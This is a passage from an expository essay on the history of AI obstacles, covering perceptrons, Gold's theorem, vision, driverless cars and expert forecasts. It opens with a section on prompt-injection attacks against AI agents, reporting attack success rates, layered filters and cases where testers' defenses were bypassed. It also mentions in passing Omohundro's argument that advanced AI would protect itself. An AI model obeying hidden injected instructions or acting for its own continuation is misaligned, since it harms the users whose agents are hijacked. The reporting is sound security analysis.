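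The July system card also compares models from several developers on 1,130 attacks. These came from work with the security company Gray Swan and others that built on a public competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). An attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic was testing its competitors, so the ranking deserves some caution. In October OpenAI published its own results for a newer model, GPT-6 Sol, which scored 97.13% against attacks hidden in outside content and 99.99% against direct ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the scores are the share of attacks that failed, about one hidden attack in 35 succeeded.

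Greater general ability does not reliably bring this kind of resistance. In Anthropic's tests of browser agents without extra safeguards, 29.7% of attacks succeeded against Mythos 5, from the company's most capable line of models, compared with only 0.93% against Sonnet 5, from a cheaper line.

### Whether rare failures are good enough

Many developers would reply that no security measure is perfect, but that several imperfect ones together can make failures rare enough. Anthropic's strongest protection puts one filter on what the agent reads and another on what it is about to do, so a successful attack has to get past the model and both filters. In the browser tests, 3.7% of attacks on Opus 5 succeeded without the filters, with successes in 11 of the 129 scenarios, and none succeeded with both filters on. Real attackers also have a harder task than the testers, because they usually don't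 know exactly how a company has set up its agent, and repeated attempts may give them away.

This is a strong reply for ordinary uses, and the improvement is real, but it isn't a guarantee, partly for statistical reasons. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of everything attackers might try, finding no failures among them would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. And they are not a random sample, because an attacker can look for a situation the testers left out.

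Failures also cluster in a few scenarios. In the coding tests with one filter on, 0.18% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded, across 40 scenarios with 200 attempts each. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, about 12 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only four did. Most scenarios were therefore safer than the average suggests, and a few were much less safe. An attacker who finds one of the less safe scenarios can exploit it repeatedly, and a single web page can reach every agent that reads it.

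Two reports from security specialists illustrate how systems can fail in untested situations. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that no attack succeeded in a commissioned test of Anthropic's coding agent, but an independent researcher later succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of attempts. *FrontierBreach*, by the security company PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider the company tested, including Google's Gemini 4.

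David C advised assuming that some attacks will succeed and limiting what they can do. An agent that reads emails from strangers, for instance, should have no more power than a stranger would. Ordinary software can enforce this limit whatever the model does, which provides a guarantee that training does not. The limit also makes the agent less useful, since people want agents that can read their messages and act on them. For tasks that can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggested not using a language model.

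### Accidents and opponents

The brittleness that worried McCarthy, Lenat and Holland has largely gone away. Developers trained systems on such varied material that ordinary users seldom go beyond what the training covered, though nobody found a way to make a narrow program fail gracefully. As with commonsense knowledge, progress required a change of method, from writing rules to learning from data, and then a large increase in scale.

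AI systems still fail on inputs chosen by an opponent. This problem has persisted through 13 years of research, several changes in network design and an enormous increase in scale, and it has appeared in systems that handle pictures, board games and text. Such a record usually points to a deep obstacle. But the share of browser attacks that succeeded without filters fell from 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 3.7% for its successor, which looks like ordinary engineering progress. Both judgements can be right because they concern different goals. Developers are using existing methods to make successful attacks rarer and harder to carry out, but no one knows how to build a general-purpose model that an opponent can't fool.

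## Two theorems taken as barriers: perceptrons and the learning of grammar

In the late 1960s researchers proved two theorems about learning that many people thought ruled out whole approaches. One concerned the perceptron, an early neural network, and helped give neural networks a reputation as a dead end. The other concerned learning a language from examples, and many linguists and psychologists took it as evidence that children are born with some knowledge of grammar. Both proofs are correct, but neural networks can still learn to write grammatical English from examples because neither theorem covers the way they do it.

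### What a perceptron cannot compute

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron in 1958. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) describes the Mark 1 machine, which had a grid of 400 sensors, 512 "association units" that each received signals from up to 40 sensors, and eight output units. An output unit fired if the weighted sum of the signals from the association units exceeded a threshold. Training changed only the weights in this sum. Rosenblatt showed that if some setting of the weights could do a task, training would find one in a finite number of steps.

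For some tasks no such setting exists. The simplest is "exactly one of two", where a unit with two inputs must fire when one of them is on, but not when both or neither are. Call the weights w₁ and w₂ and the threshold t. The task requires:

- neither input on, so the unit stays silent: 0 ≤ t
- only the first on, so it fires: w₁ > t
- only the second on, so it fires: w₂ > t
- both on, so it stays silent: w₁ + w₂ ≤ t

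Adding the two middle lines gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is zero or more, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last line. No weights satisfy all the lines, so more training cannot help.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. This hidden unit fires only when both inputs are on, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. Each input connects to the output with a weight of 1, and the output has a threshold of 0.5. With one input on, the total is 1 and the output fires. With both on, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and it does not fire. J. K. Hawkins had explained in a 1961 review that the task needed an extra layer, so this was already known by the end of the decade.

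Minsky and Papert (1969), in *Perceptrons*, proved stronger results about pictures. They connected each association unit to only a small part of the picture, since a unit connected to all of it could do the whole task alone. They showed that determining whether the number of black points is odd or even (parity) requires at least one association unit connected to every point. Determining whether the black points form a single piece (connectedness) requires, on a grid of 100 by 100 points, units that are each connected to many hundreds of points.

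Their short proof about connectedness, for units that each cover only a small circle, has the same structure as the four inequalities. It uses a long figure in two pieces. A certain change at either end joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. No unit covers both ends, so each change adds the same amount to the total with or without the other. Each change alone must push the total over the threshold, so both amounts are positive. Making both changes pushes the total higher still, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as a single piece.

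Minsky and Papert also objected to experiments that ignored what would happen once "the small model is scaled up to a usable size". For some tasks, the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest grew faster than exponentially with the number of points, and the training time could too.

Rosenblatt's colleague David Block replied that people are bad at these tasks too, since nobody can see whether a newspaper photograph has an odd number of dots. This is fair if the aim is to imitate human vision. But Rosenblatt had already admitted that he had made almost no progress on separating a figure from its background, which people do easily.

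All these theorems concern networks with one layer of adjustable weights. Minsky and Papert's view of networks with more layers was only an "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". They said that explaining or disproving this judgement was an important research problem.

### Training more than one layer

By 1969 researchers knew that hidden units would help, but they had no good way of training them. When the output is wrong, a training procedure has to work out which hidden units caused the error. Bernard Widrow, who led a group at Stanford, told Olazaran that they "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded". Part of the difficulty was that their units were all-or-nothing. A slight change to a weight usually made no difference to the output, so it didn't show whether to raise or lower the weight.

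Backpropagation removed this difficulty. Paul Werbos described it in a 1974 thesis, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. It uses units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and works as follows:

1. Run an example through the network and measure the error.
2. Calculate how much a slight increase in each output unit's total would change the error. This is the unit's share of the blame.
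3. For each hidden unit, take the blame of every unit it feeds, multiply it by the connecting weight, and add up the results. Multiply the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's own curve. Repeat this layer by layer, back towards the inputs.
4. Change every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

Widrow's rule for a single layer already reduced the error in small steps. Training more layers also required passing the error back through the weights, and Widrow recalled being unable to imagine any way to do that. Backpropagation therefore counts as a new idea, although its mathematics is only the chain rule from elementary calculus.

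Many researchers doubted that reducing the error in small steps would work in large networks. Training might stop at a "local minimum", where every small change to the weights increases the error, even though the error is still far above the lowest possible. Minsky and Papert raised this worry in the 1988 edition of their book, but it mostly went away as networks grew. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues argued that large networks rarely get stuck this way, because the error would have to rise in every direction, and a network with a million weights has a million directions. There is still no guarantee that training will find a good solution. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that training even a three-unit network is, in the worst case, as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

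A more serious difficulty was the "vanishing gradient", which Sepp Hochreiter analysed in 1991. Backpropagation multiplies the blame by a slope at every layer. If a unit with the usual smooth curve has output y, its slope is y(1 − y), which is never more than 0.25. After ten layers the slopes alone have multiplied the blame by at most

0.25¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

or less than one millionth. Unless large weights make up for this, the layers nearest the input hardly learn at all. Several changes contributed to the solution:

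| Change | What it did | Idea or engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Units with a slope of 1 whenever they are active (common from about 2011) | Stopped the slopes from shrinking the blame | Engineering: a refinement of an existing method |
| Better starting weights (2010) | Kept signals about the same size from layer to layer | Engineering |
| Shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output (2015) | Let the blame pass back without shrinking | Borderline |
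| Graphics processors and larger datasets | Made much longer training practical and useful | Engineering |

Computing power alone brought large improvements. In 2010 Dan Cireşan and colleagues reduced the error rate on a standard set of handwritten digits to 0.35% using ordinary backpropagation, several hidden layers, distorted copies of the training images and graphics processors. In 2015, shortcut connections between layers made networks with more than 100 layers practical.

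Training many layers was a deep obstacle until someone found backpropagation, and mostly an engineering obstacle after that. Networks with hidden layers can compute parity, Minsky and Papert's example, but in 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed that training by small steps still fails on some versions of it with many inputs.

### Whether the book ended the funding

According to the popular history, Minsky and Papert's book ended neural network research by cutting off its funding. In *One AI or Many?*, an essay on the site Daily Papert, Papert called this history a romantic story with echoes of a fairy tale.

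Olazaran's interviews suggest that neural-network research began to decline before *Perceptrons* appeared. Widrow's group gave up on neural networks in about 1965 and used its single-layer rule for antennas instead. A group at the Stanford Research Institute ran short of money at about the same time and moved to symbolic AI. Rosenblatt continued until his death in 1971 but could not get funding for a large machine. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, which was Rosenblatt's main funder, said Rosenblatt had this difficulty "well before" the book appeared. Growth in American science funding had also slowed from about 1965, and the Mansfield Amendment to the 1970 defence budget restricted the Pentagon to research with a direct military use.

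The book still had an effect. Many of its arguments were already circulating by the mid-1960s, and Minsky and Papert said they wrote it partly to stop money and effort going into misleading work. Olazaran calls the book the "last push". He also argues that nothing in its technical case was compelling on its own, and that Minsky and Papert won because they had stronger allies. That seems to underrate what the researchers told him, since both the Stanford group and the Stanford Research Institute group had tried and failed to train more than one layer, and gave this as a reason for stopping.

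### Gold's theorem

In 1967 E. Mark Gold asked what a learner can work out from correct sentences alone. He treated a language as a set of sentences. The learner receives sentences from an unknown language one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, as long as every sentence turns up eventually. After each one, it guesses which language the sentences come from. It identifies the language "in the limit" if at some point it guesses correctly and never changes that guess. To learn a class of languages, it must do this for every language in the class and every permitted sequence of sentences.

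*Gold's theorems and the logical problem of language acquisition* (Scholz, 2004) gives the best-known result, that no class of languages containing every finite language and at least one infinite language is identifiable in the limit from positive examples alone.

An infinite language whose sentences are "a", "aa", "aaa" and so on shows why. An opponent repeats "a" until the learner guesses the language that contains only "a", which it must eventually do or it would fail on that language. The opponent then adds "aa" until the learner guesses the language with just those two sentences, then adds "aaa", and so on. Every sentence of the infinite language eventually appears, but the learner changes its guess infinitely many times.

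Scholz illustrates the dilemma with two imaginary learners. Cautious Connie never guesses an infinite language while a finite one fits what she has heard, so she never learns an infinite language. Bold Bonnie sometimes guesses an infinite language, and if the real one is a finite part of it, no correct sentence will ever reveal her mistake.

### The argument for inborn grammar

Adults rarely tell children which sentences are ungrammatical. The philosopher Kent Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, sets out the argument many people built on this fact. If children could consider any language, Gold's theorem would make learning impossible. Children do learn, so something must limit the languages they consider. They need this limit too early to have learned it, so they must be born with it.

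The theorem seemed to give mathematical support to the linguist Noam Chomsky's "poverty of the stimulus" argument, which holds that what children hear is too limited to determine the grammar they end up with. A standard example is turning "The man who is tall is happy" into a question. Moving the first "is" to the front gives the ungrammatical "Is the man who tall is happy?" Children rarely make this mistake, although Chomsky thought they heard few sentences that would rule it out.

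Much of the force of Gold's theorem comes from requiring exact success in the worst case. Johnson shows how severe this requirement is by adding a deadline. Suppose a learner must choose between just two languages that share a few sentences, and must be right after hearing a million sentences. An opponent can present only the shared sentences, so the learner can't tell which language is correct. Parents don't do this, and a child only needs to end up speaking much as they do. Johnson compares the theorem with Gödel's, which causes no problems for calculators in practice.

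The argument also assumes that the theorem covers the class of human languages, but no human language is finite in Gold's sense. Even if children need some limit on what they consider, the theorem does not show that the limit is inborn or specific to grammar.

### Random sentences instead of an opponent

In 1969 James Horning showed that Gold's result changes if sentences arrive at random with fixed probabilities. For a broad family of grammars, a learner can then settle on a correct one with probability 1. The absence of a sentence becomes evidence, which it was not when Gold's opponent could hold sentences back. Suppose a learner is considering a grammar under which one sentence in 1,000 would have a certain form. If that grammar were right, the chance of hearing 10,000 sentences without one of that form would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or less than one in 20,000.

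Scholz points out that a learner who treated every absence as evidence would go badly wrong. Someone who has never heard "wombat" and "soliloquy" in the same clause should not conclude that grammar forbids the combination. A probabilistic learner can avoid this mistake because it would expect the combination to be extremely rare even if grammar allowed it.

Language models are probabilistic learners too, and they don't have to identify the exact grammar. They show that a system with no grammar built in can learn to write grammatical sentences from ordinary text.

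### Models trained on a child's share of words

Language models need far more text than children do. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) cites an estimate that children have heard about 50 million words by the age of five. Several studies find that children at that age process syntax much as adults do. Large models train on trillions of words, and one trillion is 20,000 times the estimate for a child.

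In the BabyLM competition, held since 2023, researchers train models on fewer than 100 million words, or fewer than 10 million. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track that adds Dutch and Chinese to English. The usual test presents pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, and a model is right when it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and individual people score close to 90%. The best model that Bazin and colleagues reviewed scored 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million.

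Models score much lower on the constructions that linguists use to argue for inborn grammar. A model trained on 10 million words scored 65% on PoSH-Bench, the test used in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument for Neural Language Models* (2026). On forming questions, models barely beat chance, and expanding the training text to 50 million words did not help. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained models on transcripts of conversations with children, and those models also failed to follow the structural rule for forming questions.

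Bazin and colleagues reject some researchers' claim that language models have refuted the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. They add that the small models' failures do not show that inborn grammar is necessary. This seems right, since a better design might succeed where these models failed. Even then, success would show only that such learning is possible, not that children learn that way.

The comparison with children is loose in any case. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the text in the first competition's datasets was developmentally plausible. Some models went through their text ten times, while children hear each utterance once. Children can also see what people are talking about and answer back. In one study, models learned as much grammar from 4.3 million words of Wikipedia as from the same amount of conversation with children. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign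 that models and children learn differently.

How children learn grammar from so little language is still an open question. It has not delayed developers of language models, because they could train their models on more text.

### Which assumption matters

Both theorems are still valid, but people misapplied them to systems outside their assumptions. They applied Minsky and Papert's theorem to networks with several trainable layers, and Gold's to learners who hear ordinary speech and need only be approximately right.

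An unrealistic assumption is also not enough reason to dismiss a theorem. A critic has to show that the conclusion fails without the assumption, as Gold's does when sentences arrive at random. Critics objected that Gold's learner has no biases, has an unlimited memory or hears sentences without context, but Johnson shows that dropping these assumptions doesn't change the result. The proof covers every possible learner, including forgetful ones and ones that prefer simple rules, and a "sentence" can include a description of the situation in which someone said it. The same test applies to objections to theorems about inferring people's preferences from their behaviour.

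Finding a way around a theorem does not by itself produce a working system. Hawkins knew in 1961 that an extra layer would overcome the perceptron's limits, but a method for training that layer did not become widely known until 1986. Horning's proof came only two years after Gold's, but his method searched through possible grammars one by one and was far too slow to learn English. Machines learned to write English fluently from text about 50 years later, using a quite different method.

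## Vision and movement: problems first judged easy

In July 1966 Seymour Papert, who later co-wrote *Perceptrons*, planned for summer workers to build a large part of a computer vision system by the end of August. Machines could not reliably name the objects in ordinary photographs until the 2010s, and robots that can do general housework have taken even longer.

### The Summer Vision Project

*The Summer Vision Project* (Papert, 1966) set three goals. The programs would first divide a camera picture into likely objects, likely background and "chaos", then describe the shape and surface of each region, and finally name the objects by matching these descriptions against a stored vocabulary. Papert split the work into ten parts among eleven people. Some measured colour and texture, while others found connected regions, traced their outlines or classified the curves.

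In July the system was to handle non-overlapping balls, bricks and cylinders on a plain background. In August it was to move on to objects with complicated surfaces, such as cigarette packs, and then to tools and cups.

Papert's stated aim for the Summer Vision Project was only "a significant part of a visual system", though people often retell it as an attempt to solve vision in one summer. He chose the task partly because people could work on its pieces independently. That was still an engineering judgement, since it assumed that the researchers already knew what the pieces were. Leslie Lamport, who wrote some of the programs the project produced, says in *Summer Vision Programs* that the memo describing them is "of no technical interest".

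### What MIT told its funder in 1970

Four years later the MIT group asked ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for more money. In *Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971*, Minsky and Papert (1970) reported that writing programs for hard technical problems had become "almost routine", as long as the knowledge involved could be put in a restricted form. Work on vision, language, planning and learning was going much less well. They thought the difficulties in all these areas centred on three problems: organising programs that use several kinds of knowledge, coping with errors and inconsistencies, and collecting general knowledge about such things as space, time and people's desires.

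Earlier vision programs had recorded the light, sharpened the contours, found edges, grouped the edges into objects and identified the objects, always in that order. A mistake at one stage spoiled the stages after it. If each of the five stages were right 90% of the time and nothing corrected the mistakes, the sequence would be right only 0.9⁵ ≈ 59% of the time. Minsky and Papert wrote that improving the stages one by one had never given satisfactory results in real conditions.

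They wanted later stages to be able to rerun earlier ones. One of their working programs used a line-finder that often missed real edges but seldom proposed false ones. A second step checked whether the lines enclosed reasonable shapes. Where they did not, the program searched again more carefully for the missing lines.

Their systems still worked well only on simple objects, lit to avoid most shadows and reflections. Texture had been one of the first items on the 1966 list, but in 1970 they admitted that "we still scarcely understand textures at all".

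Minsky and Papert had recognised within four years that vision needed new ideas. They expected these to be about representing and organising knowledge, and they called the 1960s work on perceptrons "a serious deflection". The programs that eventually recognised everyday objects were neural networks descended from the perceptron.

### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that it was fairly easy to make computers play checkers like an adult, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec recalled that researchers discovered it in the early 1970s, when they attached cameras and arms to their computers. Their reasoning programs did about as well as first-year university students, while the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

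Moravec attributed the difference to evolution. Our ancestors depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so large parts of the brain became very good at both. Because everyone has these skills, people don't notice how remarkable they are. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old, and people find it hard because their brains are poorly organised for it.

He also tried to measure the gap. He compared the nerve cells of the retina with programs that detect edges and motion, and estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to match a retina. He scaled this up to ten trillion for a whole brain. He judged that an average computer of 1991 was a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perceiving and moving.

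The paradox fits some tasks and not others:

| Task | For people | When machines could do it | Fits the paradox? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying ten-digit numbers | Hard | 1950s | Yes |
| Grandmaster chess | Hard | Late 1980s | Yes |
| Outlining the objects in a photograph | Easy | 2010s | Yes |
| Noughts and crosses | Easy | 1950s | No |
| Judging how bright a picture is | Easy | Very early | No |
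| Beating the best Go players | Hard | 2016, after object recognition | No |
| Predicting stock prices | Hard | Not reliably so far | No |

The contrast between multiplying and outlining comes from Erdil's *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024). Several of the counterexamples come from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026) that nobody has tested the paradox. Researchers mostly discuss tasks that are hard for only people or only machines, and pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both or hopeless for both, so the paradox looks like a law. A history of AI based only on famous obstacles has the same selection bias.

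The evolutionary explanation also fits language poorly. Language is recent too, yet nearly every child picks it up easily, and machines could not use it fluently until about 2020. Narayanan suspects that abstract reasoning depends on the older abilities rather than being a separate skill. He thinks it matters more whether a task has a complete set of rules, as chess does. This explains why noughts and crosses was easy, but Go also has complete rules and took until 2016.

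The paradox still holds only as a warning, which would have been useful in 1966, that the ease of a task for people is a poor guide to how much computation it takes.

### ImageNet

The annual ImageNet competition gave entrants about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories, then tested their programs on new photographs. A program could suggest five labels for each one, and it made an error if all five were wrong.

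| Year and entry | Method | Error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 winner | Hand-designed features | 28.2 |
| 2011 winner | Hand-designed features | 25.8 |
| 2012 runner-up | Hand-designed features | 26.2 |
| 2012 winner | Neural network | 15.3 |
| 2014 winner | Deeper neural network | 6.7 |
| 2015 winner | Neural network with over 100 layers | 3.6 |

One person who practised the task made errors on about 5% of the photographs.

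Hand-designed features were measurements researchers chose, such as how many edges ran in each direction within a small patch. The 2012 winner, by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, learned its own features from the raw picture. It was a convolutional network, which applies the same small set of weights at every position, so it can recognise a pattern anywhere in a picture after learning it in one place.

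Kunihiko Fukushima had described the basic layout of convolutional networks in 1980, and in 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a small one to read handwritten digits. LeCun's network had about 10,000 weights and learned from about 7,300 pictures. The 2012 network had 60 million weights and trained for five or six days on two graphics processors made for video games. It also had newer refinements, including units that eased the vanishing-gradient problem.

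Narayanan concludes that the main ideas existed before Moravec published his book, and that progress had to wait for graphics processors. Progress also depended on data, and collecting a million labelled photographs was hardly feasible before the web. Few people looked at LeCun's network in 1989 and called vision an engineering obstacle, but anyone who did would have been right. Moravec listed neural nets among the fads of the 1980s that produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. He was more accurate about hardware. The two graphics processors used in 2012 could perform about three trillion operations per second, roughly a third of his estimate for a brain.

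The 1966 judgement that vision would be easy was less accurate. Papert's plan relied on hand-written rules for matching image regions to descriptions, and adding programmers would probably not have produced a system that learned its own features. Vision was a deep obstacle in 1966 and became an engineering one during the 1980s. However, the later ImageNet scores measured average-case success, and adversarial examples still fooled the winning networks.

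### Driverless cars

In 1995 a minivan from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a 2,850-mile trip from Pittsburgh to San Diego, while people worked the accelerator and brake. With 98% apparently done, it was easy to think that driverless cars were close. Later forecasts by companies were much too early:

| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin of Google: ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years | Google's project, by then called Waymo, opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020 |
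| August 2016 | Ford: a ride-hailing car without a steering wheel or pedals by 2021 | Argo AI, the driverless-car company that Ford and Volkswagen funded, closed in 2022 |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk of Tesla: a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip that year |
| April 2019 | Musk: over a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |

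By 2026 driverless taxis were an ordinary service in some American cities. Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, reports that the addition of Denver, San Diego and Tampa in September brought Waymo's total to 14. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier. The company was also planning services in London, Munich and Singapore.

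These cars still depend on people. In California, Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car about once every 200 miles. The company also suspended freeway driving for more than two months, until the end of July.

Most of the delay in self-driving cars came from what engineers call the long tail, which consists of rare situations such as a mattress falling off a truck or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. There are so many kinds of these situations that a large fleet meets them constantly. Developers have reduced their number by limiting where the cars drive. In Quartz (2026), analysts caution that Waymo's safety record comes only from urban roads that the company had mapped in advance.

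### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Deaths are so rare per mile that it takes an enormous amount of driving to learn how often a car causes them. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, worked out how much. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile. The chance of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a car is at least as safe as human drivers, this chance must be only 5% for a car that is exactly as dangerous as they are:

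(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F)

American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which puts the required test distance at about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover it. The required distance rises as human drivers get safer. Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* gives a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would require about 294 million miles.

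These figures assume that nobody dies. With one death, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, over which there would be 96 deaths if the cars were as dangerous as those driven by humans.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven over 270 million miles without a driver in five metropolitan areas. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had there, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The evidence on injuries is strong, because injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths and a few million miles are enough to compare injury rates. The evidence on deaths alone is weaker. The total is slightly below the benchmark of 275 million miles without a death, and there have been deaths in crashes involving Waymo cars. In January 2025, for example, a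 speeding car in San Francisco hit an empty Waymo and other stopped vehicles, killing a person in one of the other vehicles.

The calculation also treats every mile as equally informative, even though the company keeps changing its software and adding new kinds of road. A fault in the software could affect the whole fleet, whereas a bad human driver endangers people around one car.

Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive enough test miles to show that self-driving cars were safe before offering them to the public. They were right, and Waymo collected most of its safety evidence while carrying paying passengers. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California alone.

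### Household robots

In 1991 Moravec expected the first "universal robots" to appear between about 2000 and 2010. They would climb stairs, handle most objects and eventually become cheap enough for some households, where they might clean bathrooms or cook gourmet meals from fresh ingredients. He thought a billion operations per second would be enough to run them. Desktop computers reached roughly that speed around 2000, but the household robot that sold widely over the next decade was the Roomba, a small vacuum cleaner.

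Moravec's prediction was more accurate for walking. He predicted that in the 2020s robots would learn by practising in simulation before they acted. In 2020 Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a controller for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation, and the robot then walked through mud, snow and running water.

Handling objects has been harder for robots than walking. In January 2026 Narayanan still listed folding clothes and loading dishwashers among the household tasks that robots might or might not soon do. Three months earlier, the company 1X had begun taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot, with deliveries planned for 2026. When Joanna Stern of *The Wall Street Journal* tried it, a person was controlling it remotely, and it took about five minutes to put three items in a dishwasher.

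A person did the seeing and planning in that test, so the robot's intelligence can't explain the slowness. Much of it presumably came from the hands, the sense of touch and the controls. Minsky and Papert had warned ARPA in 1970 that poor mechanical hands would soon limit the programs, and had asked for hands with good touch sensors.

The software also has too few examples to learn from. Language models learn from trillions of words that people had already written, but hardly anyone records how firmly they grip a wet glass, so developers have to collect much of this data by operating robots themselves. Even so, in April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes where it had never trained, though it sometimes failed.

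Programs can now recognize objects as Papert wanted them to by the end of August 1966, and in much messier scenes, but this took more than 45 years and a method that was not in his plan. Driving is solved only on roads that companies have chosen, with people on call, and general housework was still unsolved at the start of 2026. Learned methods produced most of the progress on all three problems. They succeeded first at labeling photographs, where a mistake does little harm, and much later at controlling machines whose rare mistakes can injure someone.

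## How surveys and forecasts by researchers have held up

Papert's plan for vision and the promises about driverless cars each came from a few people, and histories tend to quote the boldest forecasts. Surveys also include researchers who would never have published a forecast. Some of AI's founders expected results decades too early, but most researchers who answered surveys in the 2020s seem to have underestimated methods that already existed.

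### What the founders predicted

In *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Muehlhauser (2016) traced famous early forecasts to their original sources. Some were as optimistic as their reputation suggests. Herbert Simon said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took 40. I. J. Good, a British mathematician, guessed in 1962 that intelligent machines would bring explosive progress in science by 1978. By 1970 he had moved the date for such a machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

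Other forecasts have been retold as more extreme than they were. Simon wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in jobs involving rough surroundings, unfamiliar problems or dealing with others face to face. The forecast was wrong even with this qualification.

The most extravagant quotation is probably not genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Minsky denied it at the time and later called the quotation "made up". The article also called Alan Turing "Ronald", and a researcher who had spent much time with the reporter said that many of the article's quotations were imaginary or out of context.

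The only survey from the period suggests that the field was more cautious than its most quotable members. In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI estimated when computers would reach adult human intelligence. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said 20 to 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. No computer had reached that level by 2022, so the first two groups were wrong and only the third could still be right.

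Several leading figures in AI were absurdly optimistic between 1956 and about 1973, as the popular story says, but the field as a whole was not. Most early papers gave no forecast at all, and Muehlhauser suspects that sceptics had less reason than optimists to publish one. After 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. The boom of the early 1980s was mainly about selling expert systems. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984 to warn against inflated expectations.

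Some early doubts also proved accurate. In 1961 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, suggested that translation and pattern recognition might need a new type of computer, in which components work in groups and no single component has an easily described job. That is a fair description of a neural network, although today's networks run as software on digital chips. Two years later Shannon correctly predicted that simulated nerve cells would produce nothing spectacular for a decade or two.

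Muehlhauser was impressed by Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 attack on AI and judged it largely correct about that era's methods. But Dreyfus often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer programmed with those methods. Read literally, many of these claims turned out to be false.

### Why experts are bad at dates

In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh analyzed five famous predictions about AI: the Dartmouth proposal, Dreyfus's criticism of AI research, Searle's Chinese Room, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009, and Steve Omohundro's argument that advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. For each, they identified what kind of claim it was, which assumptions it depended on and whether anyone could test it.

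They concluded that experts were generally overconfident and judged dates poorly. This fits older research, which found that experts do well when they face similar problems repeatedly and soon learn whether they were right. Weather forecasters get that feedback every day, but someone who predicts human-level AI makes the prediction once and may not live to see the result.

Kurzweil's measured accuracy depended heavily on who scored his forecasts. When volunteers rated the forecasts he had made in 1999 for 2009, about 42% of their ratings were "true" or "weakly true", whereas Kurzweil's own count was 86%.

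Armstrong and Sotala had earlier found that over a third of dated predictions put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Predictors seem to have favored this range out of habit, but the sample was narrow. Muehlhauser examined a later version of the collection and found that about 70% of its 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of 1990s futurists, and one blogger's series of interviews.

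### The 2022 survey of language researchers

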